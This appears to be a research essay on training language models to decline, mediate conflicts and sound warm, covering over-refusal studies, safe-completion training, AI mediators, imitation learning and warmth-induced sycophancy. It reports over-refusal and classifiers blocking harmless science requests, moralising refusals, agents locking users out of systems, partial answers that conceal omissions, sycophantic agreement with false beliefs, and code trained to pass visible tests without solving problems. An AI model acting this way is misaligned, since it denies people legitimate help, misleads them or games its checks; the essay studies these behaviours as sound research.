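Developers now report that their models refuse very few harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of them and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference within the margin of error. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates of needless refusal.

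These figures come from Anthropic's own test questions, so they do not show a fall from Llama 2's 38%. On XSTest itself, *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a Qwen model needlessly refused 3.6% of the harmless questions after fine-tuning on psychologically informed refusals, fewer than before, so training on refusals doesn't have to make a model overcautious.

Some needless refusals now come from classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous topics. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests, mostly science questions. Another tester found that the system refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the biology classifier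 to block far fewer harmless requests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 said the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that the cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless uses out of caution.

A model can therefore have an excellent score while the product built on it still refuses scientists' requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) points out that, for scientific work, no shared evidence supports developers' claims of falling refusal rates. Its test uses the same idea as XSTest's pairs, keeping a biological research task fixed and changing only the target and its level of risk.

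### Judging the reply instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, which often depends on what the person intends. A question about how car thieves work could come from a thief, a novelist or someone who has just bought a car. For GPT-5, introduced in August 2025, OpenAI instead trained the model to consider whether its reply would be safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Under the new policy, the model can give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods but not details that would make a theft easier. It should still consider stated intent, so if a person says they want to blow up a building, it should politely decline to give even general information.

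Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A model receives a request and the written safety policy, reasons about the request, and chooses one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a courteous refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The demonstrations come from written instructions rather than from people skilled at declining requests.

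Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward:

reward = h × s

Here h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes doing what the person asked, offering relevant alternatives, and explaining a refusal well.

Suppose the forged doctor's note scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with a good alternative scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Adding them would give the forgery 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, almost a tie. With multiplication, a completely unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets so little that training still pushes the model towards a better reply.

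Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. The new training method made replies safer when the person's intent was unclear and kept them about as safe otherwise. Among safe replies to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a concrete alternative scores 3.

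The human ratings are more convincing, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which reply. Across 2,000 requests, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, by 56% to 32%, though those two models differ in many other ways.

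None of these ratings specifically measured politeness, so a refusal followed by a well-chosen list of alternatives could earn a high reward and still sound impersonal.

### How refusals feel to the people who get them

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each. GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to every question. Before each reply, participants read a harmless or malicious reason for asking the question. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to upset people. The table shows how much each kind of refusal changed the average rating, on seven-point scales, compared with a full answer.

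| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

People clearly preferred partial answers to other kinds of refusal. But when Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models used partial answers less often than any other kind. One reason may be that reward models often ranked partial answers last.

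Training models to copy these partial answers would be a mistake. GPT-4o was instructed to make them vague and never mention that anything was missing. Participants still rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave reasons, presumably because they couldn't see what the model had held back. A model trained on such ratings could learn to hide its refusals. A more honest partial answer would say what it leaves out, but none of the five kinds did.

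The questions, such as how vaccines work, also sounded harmless, so the ratings mostly measure how people feel when a chatbot refuses an ordinary question. That may be why offering an alternative helped so little, since someone who wants a few old jokes has no use for a substitute.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for people with a harmless reason and by about 3.0 for people with a malicious one. These totals add together several terms that the study's design makes impossible to separate. Zheng and colleagues analyse the terms separately and report the opposite, that people with malicious motives reacted worse. The totals suggest that the same words of refusal give more offence when the request was innocent and refusing it was the wrong decision.

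In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies from a system. For most of them, the system sometimes declined because it lacked the knowledge to answer. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to when a model should decline, though it can still help in choosing between two ways of declining.

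### How much of declining well fits in a formula

Declining a request may be easier to explain than comforting someone. "Say what you can't do, then offer what you can" is a short rule that covers the doctor's note well, and OpenAI produced its demonstrations from a written policy. A rubric can also describe bad manners. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives an LLM judge a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Developers can also work on the wording separately. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make a model's refusals more constructive without changing its decision to refuse.

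But a model can follow the formula and still be unpleasant. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models responded to 200 harmful requests. Of the refusals, 55% offered an alternative and 39% provided one, but 70% gave moral reasons for refusing. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% described what the person had in mind as wrong. In an attempt at compassion, some models answered requests for violent instructions by suggesting that the person see a mental health professional, which Li and colleagues think could feel like another accusation. They did not ask users, so we don't know how people take such replies.

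Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0 to 4%. They worry that models are becoming less considerate. But many of these requests deserved no apology, just as the colleague who wanted a false signature on the brake inspection deserved none, and an apology rate doesn't measure whether a model apologizes to the right people.

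Helping is harder to distinguish from preaching. For the doctor's note, a model might say, "I can't write that, but I can help you have an honest conversation with your manager." This follows the formula exactly, but the word "honest" turns the offer into a reprimand. Li and colleagues call this a normative suggestion, an alternative presented as morally better than what the person asked for. They gave a written definition to two LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 20 cases the researchers had identified, and classified the other 14 as ordinary help. GPT-5.5 did better, agreeing with the researchers on 81% of refusals. Both judges agreed with the researchers almost perfectly about apologies. As with the criteria for jokes, the results depend heavily on which judge applies the definition.

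In other cases, the formula of saying what you can't do and then offering what you can sounds cold. Suppose someone waiting for test results writes, "Just tell me the biopsy is going to be fine." A chatbot can't honestly promise that. It could follow the formula and reply, "I can't predict medical results, but I can explain how biopsies work," but that would be dismal to read late at night. "I wish I could. I don't know, and you'd know I was making it up. When do you hear?" is a much kinder reply, though it gives no information. A rule against giving information to frightened people wouldn't fix this, since some of them want to know exactly how a biopsy works.

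Asking a question first has mixed effects too. Participants in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of AI that refuses to do creative writers' work for them, said that being asked about their motives could make a refusal gentler and help them reflect. But "Why do you need it?" could sound like an interrogation to someone who wants a doctor's note.

Some AI agents have sabotaged people instead of simply declining their requests, for example by locking them out of their own systems. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) recommends a plain "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" instead, though a reply this curt may annoy the person.

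Written instructions can probably cover most of when to decline and roughly how to structure the reply. Demonstrations are more useful for teaching the wording, provided they don't all open the same way. A developer could collect several messages that ask for the same impossible promise, from someone frightened, someone joking and someone who wants the facts, and have people write a different refusal for each. The set should also include similar-sounding requests that the model should grant.

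## Calming a conflict over several turns

One reply is enough to show how to turn down a request kindly, but calming a quarrel takes several, and each has to suit the other person's reaction to the last. Suppose two flatmates are arguing in a group chat about a dirty kitchen, and a chatbot suggests that they take ten minutes apart. If one of them writes "Fine, ten minutes", the chatbot should probably stay quiet. If she writes "Don't tell me to calm down", it should drop the suggestion and find out what made her angry. A demonstration records only one of these paths. If people could react in three ways to each of the first nine replies, a ten-reply conversation could take 3⁹ = 19,683 paths.

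It can also take several turns to learn whether a reply worked. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reproduces an argument between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. A mediator asked whether the seller would give a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the seller agreed. The suggestion seemed to have worked, but the buyer then refused to apologize, the seller lost patience, and the dispute ended without a deal.

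RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution* describes research in which anger in a dispute led to more anger, and compassion led to more compassion if it came early.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, developed the standard analysis of copying an expert over many steps. Let e be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice at a given step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Let T be the number of steps, and let a bad step cost at most 1. A single mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, so in the worst case every later step goes wrong as well. The chance of making any mistake is at most e × T, and the damage is at most T, which gives:

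extra cost ≤ e × T × T = eT²

For a model with a 5% chance of error on each of ten turns, the limit is 0.05 × 100 = 5 bad turns, but the expected number is lower. The model has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing all ten turns without a mistake. If it never recovers from a mistake, the chance that turn t is bad is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, and these chances add up to an average of about 2.4 bad turns. If it always recovers by the next turn, the average is 0.5.

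In a 20-turn conversation, a model that doesn't recover averages 7.8 bad turns, compared with 1 for a model that does. Doubling the length from 10 turns therefore doubles the average number of bad turns for the model that recovers and more than triples it for the one that doesn't.

Language models have trouble recovering from early mistakes. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) cites a finding that performance fell by 39% on average when users spread an instruction over several turns, mostly because models committed to early assumptions. A model mediating a conflict could have the same problem if it decides in the second message who is to blame.

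### Correcting the learner where it ends up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
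4. Add the answers to the earlier examples, retrain on all of them, and return to step 2.

For the flatmates, a skilled mediator would write the chatbot's reply to "Don't tell me to calm down", just as clinicians could write the next reply in a crisis conversation that has gone wrong.

The error rate e now describes the situations the learner itself reaches, and the limit becomes:

extra cost ≤ u × e × T

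Here u is the most bad turns that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always repair a mistake with only one bad turn added, a 5% error rate over ten turns adds at most 0.5 bad turns. If a mistake can add three bad turns, the limit is 1.5. But if the chatbot reveals something one flatmate told it in confidence, even an expert may be unable to save the conversation. Then u could be as high as 10, and the limit is back to 5. DAgger teaches a model to repair its mistakes, so it helps less with mistakes that nobody can repair.

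### Where the theory fits conversation poorly

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where an expert can say which way to steer or when to jump. In a quarrel, two good mediators may write quite different replies, so a model can differ from its expert without making a mistake. The paper's analysis of DAgger adds up penalties of at most 1 per turn, but one insult can undo nine good replies. It also assumes that the learner can see everything relevant, but neither a chatbot nor an expert who corrects the transcript later can see that one flatmate is crying.

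The worst case is also too pessimistic in some ways, because people forgive clumsy remarks and a language model's pretraining data includes many arguments that its demonstrations don't cover.

Later theory gives another reason to doubt that errors must grow with T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes imitation with the logarithmic loss, the same kind that supervised fine-tuning uses. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, it gives this limit:

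D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

D measures how much the learner's whole conversations differ from the expert's, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. |Π| is the number of possible ways of behaving that training chooses among, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. The limit has no term for the length of the conversation.

This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given. The newer result concerns how many complete demonstrations a learner needs to get whole conversations right. It assumes that one of the behaviors the learner can choose from matches the expert's, and longer conversations may require a larger set of choices. Still, it suggests that collecting more complete conversations can partly replace correcting the learner.

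### What ratings of single messages leave out

In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) compared mediation messages written by GPT-4o with their own, using 50 invented disputes of four messages each. Evaluators who didn't know which message was which rated GPT-4o's as good as or better than the human one in 84% of cases. None of the writers or evaluators had trained in mediation or was a native English speaker, so GPT-4o's fluent prose may have given it an advantage.

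In one dispute, someone wanted a photo taken off social media, and the person who had posted it refused and mocked them. The human mediator said the poster must delete the photo because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o suggested replacing the photo with one both people would find funny, and the evaluator preferred this suggestion. But the dispute ended with the mediator's message, so nobody knows whether the poster would have agreed or made another joke. The mediator also had to speak after the fourth message, so the test did not measure whether GPT-4o would stay silent when it should.

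Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, let mediators choose when to step into recorded disputes. Of 106 people who each compared a message by GPT-4 with one by a novice human mediator, 71 preferred GPT-4's. The researchers also ran 98 live disputes with a novice human mediator in the chat. The buyer and seller reached a deal in 81% of disputes when the mediator spoke and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, but the difference was not significant. Mediators may have spoken up mainly in the harder disputes, which would hide some of their effect. The mediators rated their own contribution more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

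### An AI mediator in live disputes

Hale and Gratch put an AI mediator into live conversations. They recruited 164 people to play the seller in a dispute over a jersey, with GPT-4o playing the buyer. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller believes the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues had already used a similar dispute in *KODIS* (2025) to collect thousands of conversations from more than 75 countries.

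Some disputes had no mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and some had an AI mediator. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need to step in from 1 to 10 after each message, and the full GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above 7. The human and AI mediators had almost the same written instructions, and both could see how much each side cared about each issue.

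With the AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. These differences were not statistically significant. But with only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before it spoke to 0.18 just after. Angry people sometimes cool down by themselves, so Hale and Gratch also had the small model mark where it would have stepped into the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points or after human mediators' messages.

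However, another language model scored the emotions. Its scores agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03), which also counted as a negative emotion. A seller may also write more politely while still being furious.

The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it offered a choice between an apology in return for store credit and a full refund in return for the jersey. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise. The AI mediator's advantage in the combined value of the deals tended to be larger when the two sides cared about different issues, like the painter and the gallery in the earlier example. This result narrowly missed statistical significance.

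GPT-5 received no demonstrations for this task, so the experiment shows how well a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing can do with written instructions alone. The novices had the same instructions but made much less use of them. The result is weak evidence about professional mediators or disputes between two people, because the buyer was also a language model.

### When to step in

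Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, tested eight language models as mediators in simulated disputes, using 40 scenarios based on real conflicts and 15 variations of each. They measured how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed:

consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

If the parties reach 0.4 on the agreement scale by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. GPT-5.4-mini did best of the eight models, with an average gain of 34%. The eight did not include the strongest models of the time.

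The two models that responded fastest when agreement fell were among the three with the lowest gains. Early messages helped most when the parties were highly emotional or competitive, while later ones helped most in disputes with three parties or a long history. A demonstrator who always steps in early could therefore teach a habit that works only in some conflicts. Demonstrations should also include moments when the mediator chooses to say nothing, which a collection of good replies would leave out.

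### Practicing with a simulated opponent

In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system that lets people practice conflicts with GPT-4. It relies on a theory that sorts what people say in a conflict into strategies, including "interests" (addressing what each side needs), "rights" (appealing to rules or fairness) and "power" (using threats and coercion). Replying to a threat with another threat tends to make the conflict worse.

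GPT-4 classifies the learner's message, chooses a strategy for the opponent, and writes a reply that follows it. It also scores how likely the reply is to escalate the conflict, taking earlier scores into account so that the opponent's mood doesn't change abruptly. Learners can see other messages they might have sent, along with the opponent's likely response to each.

All 40 participants watched a four-minute video and received a list of strategies. Half also practiced with the system. Everyone then had a ten-turn argument, in a scenario new to them, with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in.

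| Average number of uses in the final argument | Video and list only | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Concrete proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | About 0 |

All four differences were significant. On a quiz about the strategies, the practice group scored 13.8 out of 20 and the others 11.3, but this difference was not significant. This resembles the result for the negotiators who improved without being able to state the principles, but with so few participants, the practice group may well have learned the principles too.

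The people who practiced also trained for longer, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time. The experiment counted the strategies people used, and the researcher followed a rule of giving way when people repeatedly used cooperative ones. The experiment therefore shows that people learned to apply the theory, but not that they could calm someone who reacts differently. The test also came right after the training. Two people who had practiced used an interests strategy only once, though they did well on the quiz. One explained that the other person in the conflict had been rude and they "did not want them to get their way".

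### Simulated opponents for training models

Developers could use a simulated opponent to collect demonstrations of whole conversations. An expert could talk to it, then go back to an important moment and try a different reply. The two versions would be identical up to that point, like Baldwin's films of the same brake conversation, and would show what each reply led to. For DAgger, the model could talk to the simulated opponent while the expert corrects its replies. A hundred conversations of ten turns each would give the expert 1,000 replies to review in each round, so developers might ask for corrections only around the moments when a conversation gets worse.

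The model could also practice without an expert, through reinforcement learning that rewards it for calming the simulated opponent. *Not Every User Says It All* describes several existing methods that train models with simulated users. But the model might learn what works on the simulation instead of what works on people. The opponent in *Rehearsal* agrees only after several messages about interests, so a model could learn to repeat "I understand your concerns" until the opponent gives in.

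Ordinary language models also make poor opponents because they give in too easily. Shaikh and colleagues ranked replies by how believable they were for teaching. A plainly prompted GPT-4 did about as well as their full system in the first three messages of a conversation but far worse in the last three, so checking only the opening messages would have missed the problem.

The choice of model to simulate the user can affect results more than the method being tested. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, gave assistants written rules such as avoiding blame and asking questions before giving advice. With one model playing the user, the rules reduced the share of conversations in which the conflict got worse from 64% to 56%. With a different model playing the user, the share was 5% even without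 the rules. A developer who tested only with the second model might conclude that the assistant hardly needed training.

Real recordings could make simulated opponents more lifelike. For *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 1,500 encounters between police and civilians from public videos, averaging about 190 turns each. They used them to train small models to play the civilian, and one of these outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger general model. But at each turn of the test, the model responded to what the real officer had said, so the test did not show whether the simulated civilian would react realistically to a better or worse officer, which is what matters for practice. Some officers in the recordings also made things worse, so developers would have to pick out the good examples before using the officers' side as demonstrations.

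*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) notes that few studies have checked whether language models behave like people in heated disputes. Until more studies do, developers could train with several simulators and test the trained model on people, including some who don't want to calm down.

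## What else a model learns when it is shown warmth

Good examples of comforting, declining and calming are nearly all warm, so a model that learns from them will probably sound warmer. It may also change in ways the examples don't show. People who want to seem kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone, and a model that has learned from human writing may pick up these habits along with the warm tone.

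In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 8B and Llama 70B. They collected 1,617 conversations that users had shared online, containing 3,667 ChatGPT replies and covering factual and technical questions, creative writing and advice. They instructed GPT-4o to make every reply sound warmer while keeping its exact meaning and accuracy, then fine-tuned all five models on the rewritten replies.

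### Sympathy and mistakes

They then gave the original and warm models questions with known answers.

| Subject of the questions | Average rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Overall, errors rose by 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4% to 35%. The rises of 10 to 30 points cited in the paper's abstract are larger than the average rise for any of the four subjects.

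When users expressed sadness along with their question, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Expressing anger or happiness did not significantly change the gap. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's beliefs whether or not they are true. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Their error rate was already about 7 points higher on the same questions without the belief, so increased sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

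### What the cold replies rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when nothing is wrong with the examples, as the fall in coding scores after DITTO showed. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the type of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. In the first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they ran this check on only two models.

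The cold replies make it unlikely that the conversations or the training settings caused the errors, at least in GPT-4o, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B. Other checks ruled out simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those standard tests would have missed most of the damage.

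But the cold replies are also more direct and concise than the warm ones, and learning to write that way might itself make a model more willing to correct people. A closer comparison would use the original replies, with their tone unchanged.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One copy of each model was trained on the original replies and another on warm versions of them. The table shows the average results across the three models for the tests both studies used.

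| Subject of the questions | Change in accuracy, original replies | Change in accuracy, warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Overall, the original replies did as much damage as the warm ones, but results varied by model. On trivia, Llama and Qwen each lost four more points with warm replies than with the originals, while DeepSeek lost nine fewer.

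Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the damage is training on conversations that look unlike the tests, not warmth. This is a serious objection to the earlier result for Llama 8B, which had no cold control. The objection is weaker for the larger models, because they stayed accurate after training on the cold replies. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, which may have caused damage that a smaller set would not. Settling the matter would require training the larger models on the original replies from the first study.

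The second study also provides little evidence about sycophancy. On its test, the three models resisted the user's view only about 4 to 6% of the time before any training, so they could hardly get worse. A different kind of experiment does link sycophancy to an agreeable manner. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters of different temperaments. More agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the models, but not in the other four.

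### Warm replies that disagree

If warmth does make models less accurate, a model may still be able to learn warmth without losing accuracy if its training examples are warm only where that is appropriate. Shi and colleagues tried this with a second set of 4,803 examples. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the situation: direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm for users seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support.

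Both versions reduced factual accuracy much less than the shared conversations had. The two versions differed most clearly on an honesty test, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it reports without pressure.

| Model | Honesty before training | All replies warm | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
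| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Matched tone also beat constant warmth on this test in all three models when Shi and colleagues used the larger set of conversations. So although the paper defends empathy, its results give some support to the worry about constant warmth. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The firm replies probably also taught the models to disagree as well as to sound firm, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Matching the tone also had drawbacks, including an 11-point drop in Llama's score for writing code.

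Choosing a tone by subject is too crude for many messages. Suppose someone writes, "I feel awful watching my sister like this. Antibiotics will clear up her flu, won't they?" This is both a medical question and a request for comfort. A good reply might be, "I'm sorry, it's miserable seeing her so ill. Antibiotics won't help with flu, though, because it's a virus. How high is her temperature?"

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, though they did not test it. *FIGS* (2026) offers a useful template for such examples. For each of 50 messages, a language model wrote two replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One ended with the conclusion the facts supported, and the other endorsed what the user wanted to hear. *FIGS* used these pairs to test whether a judge could tell warmth from false agreement, but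 a developer could train on similar pairs, with the honest reply as the preferred one. Because both replies are equally warm, this training would not reward the model for becoming colder.

There is some evidence that training can separate the two. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made every model tested both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a test of general knowledge.

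### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

Warmth could also turn up in conversations unrelated to the examples. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied what they call persona generalization, in which a model learns a behavior in one domain and then shows it in domains absent from its training examples.

The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on replies with one of two faults. Some replies gave unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner to skateboard down the biggest stairs without protective gear. Others were sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. In one, a user believes a company accused by a competitor should send over all its confidential information, and the reply tells him he is absolutely right. They varied the training settings widely, then had an LLM judge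 measure how often each fault appeared in the training domain and in others, such as cooking or finance.

Plotted as percentages, the two rates need not form a straight line. They came close to one after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Written Φ⁻¹, it turns 50% into 0, 90% into about 1.28 and 10% into about −1.28. The relationship is:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

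Here α is the line's intercept and β is its slope. This example uses the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. If a model gives unsafe advice in 90% of medical replies, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28, or about 0.27, which converts back to an unsafe-advice rate of about 61% elsewhere. If the medical rate is 50%, the right-hand side is −0.5, which converts back to about 31%.

The models mostly fell near the same line for a given pair of domains. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four of the models to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. With the invented values, a developer could cut the rate elsewhere from 61% to 31%, but only by letting the rate in the training domain fall from 90% to 50%. That drop is no loss when the behavior is a fault, but it would not be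 worthwhile if the developer wanted to teach the behavior.

Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another. For example, a model that flattered 90% of users with legal questions would flatter about 90% of those with financial questions. Unsafe advice spread less.

The researchers could also change the slope for unsafe advice by training only three of the model's layers, which process text in sequence. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. With the invented intercept of −0.5, a medical rate of 90% would give a do-it-yourself rate of 62% with the first three layers trained and 49% with the last three. At a medical rate of 50%, both slopes give 31%, so training later layers helps only once the model has learned the behavior well. The same pattern appeared in comparisons between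 models with similar rates in the training domain. Where those rates were at least 50%, training the last layers typically gave 28 points less unsafe advice elsewhere, but across all rates the typical difference was only 2 points.

For sycophancy, the choice of which layers to train made no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy inherently spreads more easily. The test questions may also contribute, because the sycophancy questions for every domain came from one source. In the published examples, a user gives a first name and states a mistaken belief, and a model could learn to agree whenever that pattern appears, whatever the subject. By contrast, most of the questions that tested for unsafe advice in other domains came from a different source than the training questions.

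The rates also depend on how the replies are judged. Under stricter criteria, 4.3% of a large sample of replies counted as unsafe, compared with 25.4% under the main criteria, but the lines and the effect of the layers remained similar.

### The pull of the default character

The character a model plays during training affects how far a behavior spreads, as does the subject of the examples. A chat model acts as a helpful assistant unless instructed otherwise. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this default persona also influences every other character the model plays. If so, a behavior learned by a character close to the default should spread widely, and one learned by a more distant character should mostly stay with that character.

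To test this, they taught two small models four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They taught each behavior separately under 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. To measure how far a behavior was confined to its training prompt, they subtracted its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

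Before this training, they had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The behavior spread more narrowly when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

The correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also moved one character closer to the default. They trained a model to reply as a "playful mentor" the same way it would with no system prompt, then taught it sycophancy in the mentor role. Sycophancy was then less than 6 points more common in that role than elsewhere, compared with 26 points without the first step. However, when the first step used two unrelated characters instead, the mentor's distance from the default barely changed, yet the difference still fell to about 17 points. Extra training of any kind may therefore explain part of the effect.

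*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, which began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. OpenAI had been rewarding a playful style under an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to favor replies that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But as mentions rose under Nerdy during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

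Some of the replies that mentioned goblins then became training examples for later models. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins more often than the previous model. A phrase like "that sounds really hard" could spread the same way if developers rewarded it in conversations about distress and then reused the model's replies as training examples.

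### Keeping warmth where it belongs

Developers usually want an ordinary assistant to comfort people without special instructions, so they would teach warmth under the default persona. If Zhao and colleagues are right, warmth learned that way will tend to spread widely. And if warmth behaves like sycophancy, training only the later layers will not stop it from spreading.

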